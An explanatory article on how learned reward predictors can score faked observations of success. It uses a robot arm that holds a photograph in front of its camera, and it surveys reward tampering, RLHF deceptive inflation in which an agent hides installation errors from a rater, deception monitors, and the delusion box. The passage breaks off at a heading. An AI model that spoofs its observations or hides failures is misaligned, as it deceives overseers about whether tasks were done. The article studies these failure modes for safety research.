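# How learned reward predictors score faked observations of success

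## Agents that plan with a learned reward predictor

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the software that controls a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Most physical tasks, unlike video games, do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody quite knows how to write a reward as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. Engineers therefore often train a neural network to estimate the reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, and choose between actions by comparing the rewards they predict for each. If an action makes the sensors show a success that has not happened, the reward predictor may score it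 as highly as a real success, and the agent may then choose that action.

In a simple example, a robot arm must put a block in a bin. The agent's only observations are pictures from a fixed camera pointed at the bin. A photograph of the bin with the block inside lies within the arm's reach. The arm can put the block in the bin, or it can hold the photograph in front of the lens. Holding up the photograph is a spoof, an action that makes the observations show success without achieving it.

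Laboratories run robots much like this one, apart from the photograph. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained an industrial arm to move balls from one bin to another, using a single third-person camera image and readings from the arm's joints and gripper. Within eight hours of practice, the arm was picking up 2.5 objects a minute on average.

### State, observation and latent state

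The state is how the world actually is, including facts that no sensor shows. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one time step, here one camera frame. A task is partially observable when the observations leave some of the state open. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, write such a task as three probability distributions, with $s$ for state, $a$ for action, $o$ for observation and $r$ for reward:

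- $s_t \sim p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$: the new state depends on the old state and the action;
- $o_t \sim p(o_t \mid s_t)$: the observation depends on the state;
- $r_t \sim p(r_t \mid s_t)$: so does the reward.

The reward depends on the state, but the agent gets only the observation, and two different states can produce the same frame. For example, a camera can record the same frame from a full bin as from an empty bin hidden behind a good photograph of a full one.

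How much this matters varies by task. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, contrast Atari games, where the screen shows everything at once, with three-dimensional mazes, where an agent needs some memory of what lies outside its view. Robotics is closer to the mazes, but researchers sometimes treat a robot's image observations as its entire state. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) do so explicitly in *WMPO* and leave partially observable tasks to later work. This assumption makes the photograph problem impossible to describe, because the full bin and a perfect picture of it count as the same state.

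Memory can recover some of the information that a single frame loses. If earlier frames show the arm picking up a photograph and bringing it towards the lens, they are evidence that the next frame shows the photograph. World models store this evidence in a latent state, an internal vector that summarises past observations and actions. Ideally, this vector would be a belief state, which summarises everything the history implies about the environment's true state, but in practice it holds whatever training caused the network to keep. In a footnote to *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) warn readers not to confuse the model's latent states with the unknown true states of the environment. Papers in this area often use the letter $s$ for both.

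### One planning step

PlaNet, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built, shows the procedure most plainly. It has an encoder, which produces the latent state; a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action; and a reward head, the learned part that outputs a predicted reward from a latent state. At each time step it does the following:

1. The encoder turns the history of frames and actions into an estimate of the current latent state.
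2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each candidate, the transition model rolls the latent state forward step by step, with no new camera frames coming in.
4. The reward head scores every predicted latent state along the way, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The planner keeps the best candidates, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats this for several rounds. This search is known as the cross-entropy method.
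6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan. A new frame arrives and the whole procedure starts again.

PlaNet also learns a decoder that rebuilds camera frames from latent states, but it uses the decoder only to provide a training signal and generates no images during planning.

In symbols, the planner searches for the action sequence that maximises

$$\hat J = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat r(\hat z_{t+k}),$$

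where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the latent state that the world model predicts for $k$ steps ahead, $\hat r$ is the reward head, and $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The sum contains no reward that the agent has received. Received reward, where the agent gets any, matters only earlier, as training data for the head. What the planner maximises is the head's output on predicted latent states, and if that output is high for a situation in which the task has failed, the planner will steer towards the failure.

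In the bin example, suppose that the planner looks 15 steps ahead and the head outputs about 1 for every step at which the bin appears full, and 0 otherwise. Carrying the block takes until step 12, so that plan scores about 4. The photograph can be in front of the lens by step 4, so the spoof scores about 12, and the planner chooses it. Now suppose that the head outputs only 0.1 for latent states in which a photograph covers the lens, and that nothing else about the agent changes. The spoof's score drops to 1.2, and the planner chooses to carry the block.

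The spoof has an advantage here because reward is summed over steps, and some designs remove that advantage. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for improving robot policies inside a world model, ends an imagined rollout as soon as a success classifier's confidence passes 0.90, so that a policy cannot keep collecting reward after completion. Under that rule the two plans would roughly tie, which is still a bad result because the score would not favour moving the block.

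PlaNet searches for actions afresh at every time step. Other agents use rollouts inside the world model to train a policy in advance, which is a network that maps a latent state directly to an action. *LaLa-World* (2026) classes PlaNet as a search method and the Dreamer family of agents as trained policies. Both can be called planners, because both look for actions with high predicted reward. In DayDreamer, the imagined rollouts run for 16 steps, and another network estimates the reward after that. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) extends the approach with Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone. It reached a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, while experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find one. All of its reinforcement learning took place on rollouts that the world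 model generated and the reward head scored. An agent trained this way could learn a spoof entirely inside the world model and perform it for the first time on a real robot.

Other planners have no reward head. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a planner that ranks candidate plans only by the squared distance between the last latent state each plan leads to and the encoding of a goal image supplied by the designer. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also scores a plan by its final latent state. The photograph looks even more troublesome for these planners, because a picture of the goal that fills the frame should encode to a latent state very close to that of the goal itself.

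Planners also exploit errors in the world model, which are a separate problem from spoofs. Hafner and colleagues noted that a purely deterministic transition model makes its inaccuracies easy for a planner to exploit, and *Dream to Remember* avoids training a reward model inside one of its two world models because that world model is too inaccurate to optimise a policy in. In the photograph example, the world model may correctly predict what the camera will show. Better prediction would not prevent this spoof and could make it more likely, since an agent with a poor world model might never work out what the photograph does.

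### What the head takes in, and who labels its examples

Reward heads differ in how much information they take as input. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-training method, uses a classifier on the current observation alone and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. The heads in PlaNet and DayDreamer take the latent state, which can carry information from earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues slide a window along the predicted video and count the attempt as a success if any clip passes a threshold, so a photograph that stayed in view for one clip might be enough. Christiano and colleagues used the observation and action in their simulated-robot tasks and the last four frames in Atari, and noted in a footnote that a partially observable task might call for a function of the whole sequence of observations.

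The reward predictor learns from labeled examples, whatever its input. The labels can come from a programmed signal, a person watching the sensor feed, or an inspection of the true outcome.

In DayDreamer's two-bin task, a programmed signal gives the arm +1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it back in the same bin and +10 for placing it in the other one, and the reward head learns to predict these numbers. The program detects a grasp from a sensor reading that shows the gripper only partly closed, so presumably anything of about the right width between the fingers would register as a grasp. Programmed signals are more reliable inside games and simulators, where the program can read the state directly. Dreamer 4's labels, for example, came from the event records that accompany its 2,541 hours of Minecraft play.

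Christiano and colleagues took the second route, a person watching the feed. Their raters compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. The reward predictor $\hat r$ then fits the rule

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. The method allows for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. That covers carelessness, but a convincing photograph would push every rater in the same direction. The worry has a precedent in the same project: OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows a robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

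Inspecting the outcome means that a person looks in the bin. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) label each real trial a success or failure when they reset the robot, and whoever resets the scene can easily notice an empty bin. They use these labels to fine-tune a vision-language model, which then judges the videos that a world model generates. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the operator steers the robot through the task and clicks a button when it succeeds. The camera images from that moment become the positive examples for a classifier. For some tasks, the researchers also recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives to make the classifier more accurate. In both projects, the reward predictor still gets only images as input, so inspection makes its training labels more accurate without showing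 it more of the scene.

Even a careful human label is a different thing from the outcome, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, are unusually explicit about this. They train a visual success classifier on an operator's confirmations and write

$$\Pr(C=1 \mid o) = q(o)\,\Pr(Y=1 \mid o),$$

where $Y$ is true success, $C$ is the operator's confirmation, and $q(o)$ is the chance that the operator confirms a success that has really occurred. If $q$ is constant, the classifier's scores still rank observations correctly by their chance of success. If $q$ varies with the scene or with the operator's attention, even the ranking can go wrong. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues test the classifier on its agreement with confirmations and do not claim to measure true success. The equation also rests on an assumption, which they state, that every confirmation is valid. An operator who watched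 the bin only through the camera could be fooled into confirming the photograph, giving $C=1$ with $Y=0$, and the equation has no place for that.

### Faked input, altered heads and badly specified rewards

People often use "reward hacking" to cover several ways an agent can collect reward without doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the input to the reward function, tampering with the reward function itself, and gaming a badly specified reward function. The robot and its bin can illustrate all three.

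Putting the photograph in front of the camera is input tampering. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the features of the state that matter for the task. Some variation in this relation is normal, for instance when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing it outside the range the designers intended. They restrict the relation to task-relevant features so that the definition covers cases like a picture in front of a camera. In one sense the camera is working properly, since it shows whatever is in front of it, but the frame no longer reflects the contents of the bin. Their other examples include a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived and, at the extreme, the delusion box, a hypothetical device through which an agent controls everything it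 observes.

A robot would be engaging in function tampering if it got into the computer running the reward head and replaced the head with a program that always outputs 1. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this is possible in principle because some physical device has to compute any reward, however abstract. Everitt and colleagues also count it as function tampering when an agent corrupts the feedback used to train its reward function.

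An agent can exploit a badly specified reward without interfering with anything. DeepMind (2020) describes a simulated robot whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the block over. In the bin example, the designers might reward having the block between the bin's walls, which the arm could achieve by turning the bin upside down on top of the block. Every sensor reading would be accurate, and the head would score exactly what its designers specified.

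Authors draw these distinctions somewhat differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) groups interference with the observation with interference with the code, while Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering separately but also call it a special variety of gaming. Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The robot breaks the link between mess and observation without faking anything in particular.

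How reward predictors score faked success is a question only about input tampering, which differs from tampering with the reward head in how planning affects it. Everitt and colleagues describe a defence against function tampering in which the agent judges all future situations by its current reward function. A planner like PlaNet's already does this within a planning step. It uses the existing head to score a plan to rewrite that head, and there is no particular reason for the score to be high. This defence does not help against the photograph, because the existing head, working normally, gives a high score to the predicted view of a full bin.

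## What a reward predictor can do when the fake looks identical

A reward head whose score depends only on the current frame must give identical frames identical scores. If the photograph produces exactly the same frame as a full bin, the head scores the two equally, regardless of network size or training time.

The score they share depends on the training data. Suppose that $n$ training frames are identical and have labels $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each 1 if the block was really in the bin and 0 if it was not. The head can output only one number, $c$, for all of them. Training by squared error favours the $c$ that minimises

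$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c - r_i)^2.$$

The derivative, $2\sum_i (c - r_i)$, is zero when $c$ is the average of the labels. Classifiers usually train with a different penalty, cross-entropy, which has its minimum at the same average. So if the labels are accurate, a well-trained head outputs the fraction of training frames with this appearance that came from real successes.

Suppose 1,000 training frames show a full bin and 990 of them are real, so the head outputs 0.99 for a full-bin frame. The planner now compares two plans by their final frame alone, so the photograph gains nothing from being quicker. Carrying the block produces a full-bin frame with probability 0.7, because the arm sometimes drops the block. Holding up the photograph produces one with probability 0.95. If every other frame scores 0, carrying the block scores 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69 and holding up the photograph scores 0.95 × 0.99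 ≈ 0.94, so the planner selects the photograph.

The head is correct about its training data, where 99% of such frames were real. But that figure is an average over all the ways those frames were produced, and the planner can pick a way that was rare in training and never succeeds.

An obvious response is to collect fakes and label them correctly. With 1,000 of them added, 990 of 2,000 full-bin frames are real and the retrained head outputs 0.495. Carrying the block now scores 0.35 and the photograph 0.47, so the photograph still wins. More fakes would lower both scores and leave their ratio unchanged. In general, if the full-bin frame scores $c$ and every other frame scores $e$, a plan that produces the full-bin frame with probability $q$ scores

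$$e + q(c - e).$$

As long as $c$ is greater than $e$, the plan with the higher $q$ scores higher. If $c$ falls below $e$, the planner avoids full-looking bins, and leaving the block on the table scores higher than either plan. No value of $c$ makes carrying the block score higher than both alternatives.

A reward threshold produces the same result more abruptly. In this example, 165 correctly labelled fakes would push the output below PAKT's threshold of 0.85, and the robot would stop earning reward for real successes too.

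All this assumes that somebody checked the bin. A labeller who sees only the frame marks every full-looking bin as a success, so the score never falls, however many fakes the engineers add. The problem is also harder to notice, because the head's error on these frames is zero. With correct labels, its average squared error on them is $c(1-c)$, which rises from about 0.01 to 0.25 when the engineers add the fakes, a sign that the frame leaves out something important.

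### Three grades of indistinguishability

A fake can be identical to the real thing in a weaker or a stronger sense, and which sense applies determines what could still expose it.

In the weakest sense, a fake looks identical if the current frame matches one from real success. A reward head that takes only that frame as input cannot distinguish the fake from real success, but one with memory might. A photograph that the arm itself puts in place is normally identical only in this sense, because the arm's earlier movements differ from those of carrying a block.

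In a stronger sense of "identical", the whole history of observations and actions is the same. No head can then tell the fake from real success, however much it remembers, because the history is all the evidence the agent has. An agent's own deliberate spoof will rarely produce an identical history, because the history includes the actions the agent took to set it up. Identical histories are more likely when someone else did the faking. Suppose that in one session out of 100, a visitor hangs the photograph close to the lens before the robot starts. The first frame shows a full bin either way, so the best score a head can give it is 0.99.

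The agent could still find out by moving its gripper between the camera and the bin. If the gripper does not appear in the frame, something is covering the lens. After this check the histories differ, and a good head could output nearly 1 if the gripper appears and nearly 0 if it does not. The expected score before the check is still 0.99, so checking helps only if the agent can act on the result, for example by removing the photograph and fetching a block. A planner like PlaNet's compares fixed sequences of actions, which cannot branch on the result of a check, so it would not account for this benefit.

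In the strongest sense, a fake looks identical to real success when no evidence anyone could ever gather would separate the two. Work on predictive state representations, which describe a system entirely by predictions of what it will do, makes this precise. A test is a sequence of future actions together with the observations that might follow. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) counts two histories as equivalent when every finite sequence of future actions gives the same probabilities of observations after both. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) arranges these probabilities in an infinite matrix, with a row for each history and a column for each test, so equivalent histories have identical rows. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) explains that, in the standard linear version, the probabilities for all tests can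 be worked out from those for a finite "core set" no larger than the number of underlying states.

The photograph easily fails such tests, which include moving the gripper and nudging the bin. If the designers wanted one particular block in the bin, swapping it for an identical one while nobody was watching might pass. No sensor, memory or inspection would help a reward head detect that swap. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) describes knowing the outcomes of all possible tests as knowing everything about a system's state, and on that view swapping the blocks doesn't change the state at all. However, which tests are possible depends on the equipment. Putting a scale under the bin or having a person look inside adds new columns to the matrix.

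### Human feedback with a limited view

Human raters are not always as naive as the labeller above, and may make some allowance for misleading appearances. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues.

In their model, the world passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return $G(\vec s)$, the total reward along the way. The rater sees only the observations $\vec o = \vec O(\vec s)$ and has a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind them. The rater values the observations at the expected return under this belief and prefers one clip to another with a probability that depends on the difference between their values. The learning algorithm, however, assumes that the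 rater saw the states themselves. With unlimited comparisons it learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s'),$$

which measures how good the sequence looks to the rater. Training then favours the policy $\pi$ with the highest average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, when the designers wanted the highest average of $G$, written $J(\pi)$. Two sequences with the same observations always have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the limit on frames applies here to whole clips.

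Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error $E^+$ as the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or 0 if it does not. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short, or 0. A bar marks the average over what a policy does. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if its $\bar E^+$ and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher;
- *overjustification* if its $\bar E^-$ and its $J$ are both lower.

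A policy that inflates gets better ratings while misleading the rater more. Overjustification occurs when a policy gives up real return while correcting the rater's underestimate of its performance. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend the effect.

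Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Let $\pi$ be a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$, and let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof is short. By definition $\bar E^+ - \bar E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$ for any policy, and subtracting this equation for $\pi^*$ from the one for $\pi$ gives

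$$[\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)] + [\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi)] = [J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one on the left must be. If the first is positive, $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification. With the original head, the photograph is deceptive inflation because it raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 0.69 to 0.94 and $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 0.94.

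The theorem does little more than classify the ways in which the best-looking policy can fall short of the best one. It doesn't show when that will happen, and the paper's examples are more informative on that point.

In the main one, an agent in a computer terminal has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a working CUDA installation adds another 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also redirect error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure carries an extra penalty $r$. Suppose $r = 1$ and the installation has a 50% chance of working.

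If the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the agent either stopped there, which has a return of 1, or hid a failure, which has a return of −5. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at −2. An openly reported failure has a return of −4, so hiding the failure raises the rater's estimate by 2 points even though it lowers the actual return by 1.

| Plan | True average return | Average return as rated |
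|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the plan that hides errors unless the rater's probability for a hidden failure exceeds $5/(5+r)$, which is about 83% here. When Lang and colleagues trained a policy with a simulated rater, it switched plans at the predicted threshold.

More suspicion does not always help. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should install the drivers and stop. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that plan at −4.4. RLHF then selects an openly logged attempt, whose average return is −2.5. In this example of overjustification, the agent makes a probably futile attempt because stopping would look worse.

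Lang and colleagues give an example in which raters cannot make the best action score highest, however they score what they see. There are three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $c$ is the best. The outcomes of $b$ and $c$ look the same, except that $c$ occasionally leads to $a$'s outcome instead. If the shared appearance scores higher than $a$'s outcome, $b$ scores highest on average, because it produces that appearance every time. If it scores lower, $a$ scores highest. The bin example has the same structure, where $c$ is carrying the block, $b$ is the photograph and $a$ is leaving the bin empty.

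The model makes several simplifications. It assumes that people compute expected returns over complete sequences of states. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The agent in the model also observes the full state, which a robot with one camera does not. This difference matters less than it might seem, because a robot needs only to predict the camera frame to choose the photograph. Finally, observations depend only on the state, so the model leaves out agents that tell the rater what they have done.

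### Recovering the true return

The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the observations and reasons perfectly about the environment, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$. Such a rater would value a full-bin frame at 0 if the robot was using the photograph and at 1 if it was carrying the block. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Even with such a rater, a head that takes in only frames could not learn properly, because it has to give the frame the same score for both plans.

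A more practical idea is to keep the rater's limited view but correct for it. Suppose that the learning algorithm knows the belief $B$ exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons then determine the true return up to a constant and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity,

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The first part, $\ker B$, contains the changes to the return that average to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. The second, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains the returns that some reward function on states could produce. Any change that lies in both sets does not affect the feedback.

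The ambiguity can be dangerous. Suppose a rater values a real success at 1 and a photograph at 0, and believes that a full-looking bin is real with probability 0.99. The rater then values the frame at 0.99. Someone with the same belief who valued a real success at 0.9 and a photograph at 9.9 would give the same rating, since 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.99. Without further assumptions, the algorithm cannot distinguish a rater who wants real successes from one who wants photographs. Lang agreed with a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *When Your AIs Deceive You* that even if we had the return function on observation sequences, "we'd still be doomed".

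The CUDA example has the same defect, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent redirected its errors. With the numbers in the table, an algorithm with a correct model of the rater still learned to hide errors. It found the best policy in the other three cases that Lang and colleagues tried. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted an ambiguity there too.

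Other kinds of limited view are less harmful. In one example, each of two outcomes produces its own observation two times out of three and the other outcome's observation the rest of the time. With true rewards of −1 and 2, a well-informed rater values the two observations at 0 and 1. The algorithm can recover the true difference of 3 from that difference of 1, so random noise does less damage here than a perfect fake. Lang and colleagues also describe two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and this difference in timing is enough to recover the value of each. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the recovered return.

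### Extensions and replies

Specifying a belief over every possible sequence of states is infeasible outside toy problems. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with a belief about a list of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. In one of their examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The reviewer believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so the ratings don't show how much the reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that gives positive reward to vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the earlier one.

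For the bin, this suggests showing raters one clumsy photograph with visible edges, since their reaction would reveal that they do not want photographs. But to apply that to a perfect photograph, the algorithm would have to recognise the photograph and know that the raters had mistaken it for a full bin. Lang and Forré show that the algorithm does not need an exact model of the raters' beliefs if a more general model can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity. As a preliminary proposal for later experiments, they suggest building the general model from the internal representations of large pretrained models.

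*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also provides evidence from real raters, and it distinguishes a language model's actual correctness from human ratings and from the automatic reward used in training. RLHF raised the training reward without a comparable gain in correctness, and people with limited time or expertise came to overestimate the model's performance. *RLHS* (2025) is about a different weakness, people's failure to predict how an interaction will affect them later. It criticizes the analysis by Lang and colleagues for stopping when the interaction ends.

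An agent that hides information need not have bad goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants. It proves that the assistant's best policy sometimes includes an action that shows the user less than an otherwise equivalent one, because the choice itself can tell the user something only the assistant knows. A user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty.

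Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, do not model the rater's beliefs, which they argue nobody can specify by hand for open-ended language tasks. They restate the result of Lang and colleagues as an inequality about evaluation error, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. The best-looking policy's error must exceed the truly best policy's error by at least the true return that the best-looking policy loses. In the bin example, the photograph's error is about 0.95 higher, which is more than the 0.7 of true return that it loses.

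Their remedy is to train a second model, a monitor, to find deception in the full record of what the agent did. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent for those it confirms. In experiments with small language models, this method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. A monitor with the robot's full record could detect the arm reaching for a photograph, but not a photograph that a visitor had hung before the session began, unless the robot did something to test the view.

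## The delusion box and utilities defined over a learned model

A photograph in front of the lens fakes a single picture. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the extreme case, an agent that can make its sensors show anything, and asked which kinds of agent would use that power. The answer depends on the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent. The reward head does this job for a planner like PlaNet's.

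Their device, the delusion box, sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Every action has two parts, written $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the world in the usual way, and $d_t$ is a program for the box to run. When the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box is therefore a function from observations to observations, which the agent writes as part of its action. At first, the function changes nothing. Holding up the photograph amounts to choosing a constant function, which turns every frame into the same picture of a full bin.

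The agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Ring and Orseau keep this design and try four different utility functions.

### Four agents with access to the box

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1, and the only thing that might hold it back is doubt about whether the box exists. Let $P(DB)$ be the agent's probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward that the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. An agent that tries the box gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so it expects at least $P(DB)$. An agent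 that leaves the box alone gets $\bar r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not. Trying the box is better once

$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and with $\bar r = 0.9$, by the time it is 91% sure. Both thresholds are overestimates, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward if there is no box. If the agent expected $\bar r$ from honest work whether or not the box existed, it would use the box once $P(DB)$ exceeded $\bar r$, which is 50% in the first example.

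*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward signal with about $10^{16}$, the largest number feasible in the program. This is far larger than any reward the agent could earn by following the rules.

A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility is a function $g(o_1, \dots, o_k)$ of its observations, equal to 1 at the moment when they show that it has reached its goal and 0 at all other times. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy $g$, and $l$ the number of steps that the agent needs without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-n}$ and the honest route at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

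$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

If faking a full bin takes 4 steps and filling it takes 12, the threshold is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, so the agent would try the box on a faint suspicion that it exists. The threshold is this low only because faking is faster. If both routes took equally long, it would be 1, and the agent would have no reason, on this argument, to use the box. Both thresholds apply only if carrying the block always works. If it succeeded only 70% of the time, the threshold at equal speed would be 0.7.

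A prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. If its prior gives an environment $q$ the probability $\rho(q)$, it makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it learns to predict $q$. Many possible environments contain a delusion box, and their combined probability is larger than that of the true environment, so the agent learns that the box exists before it learns everything else. If the combined probability is $2^{-20}$ and the probability of the true environment is $2^{-1000}$, the agent discovers the box after about 20 errors, while learning the whole environment takes about 1,000. It can then program the box to show a blank screen and correctly predict a blank screen forever.

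A knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite aim. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $h$ is its history, so it prefers histories that its prior made improbable and that rule out as many environments as possible. The box is a poor source of such histories because its output comes from a program the agent wrote, and can at most confirm that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that an idealised version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of its environment, will not consistently use the box. Random noise might still distract an agent that values improbable observations. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents an agent that does not count noise as information.

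Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent would not be much use for the bin task, because its utility would come only from learning what is in the bin.

### The closest match to a reward head

The goal-seeking agent is the best model of a planner whose reward head takes camera frames as input, because both compute their score from the observations themselves, as $g(o_1, \dots, o_k)$ or $\hat r(o_t)$, and neither receives a separate number to overwrite. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and keep watching the world, because the reward and the camera frame are separate parts of its observation. To fake success, the goal-seeking agent has to replace the frames it would otherwise use to see. In Ring and Orseau's words, agents like this end up "blinding themselves from the real world".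 A robot with a photograph in front of its only camera cannot see what is in the bin or whether someone is coming to take the photograph away.

The match is imperfect because a designer writes $g$ by hand, whereas a reward head learns from labelled examples and may respond to things that nobody intended. PlaNet's planner also adds up reward over many steps, while $g$ gives reward only once.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program, so an agent that can't see its real surroundings is in more danger. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The box supplies perfect reward, so the one remaining danger is that something will change the agent's program, and it can still watch for that while using the box. A goal-seeking agent can't watch for danger and fake its observations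 at the same time. Ring and Orseau think it might first find a safe place to use the box, or it might pursue the goal without the box, depending on which is more dangerous.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, so the results are less firm than the formulas make them look. The agents are also uncomputable, meaning that no computer could run them exactly. Ring and Orseau defend this choice by arguing that only an uncomputable agent can be sure of finding the optimal strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable ones.

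The assumption that matters most for robots, given in a footnote, is that the agent has already explored its environment and become as sure as necessary that the box exists. Real agents may never become that sure. A Bayesian agent whose prior makes unfamiliar actions look dangerous may never try the action that would reveal the box, and a robot whose training data contain no photographs may be unable to predict how a photograph would affect its camera's view. So the argument shows what an agent with an observation-based utility would do once it understood the spoof, but not how soon it would understand it.

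### Scoring the inferred state

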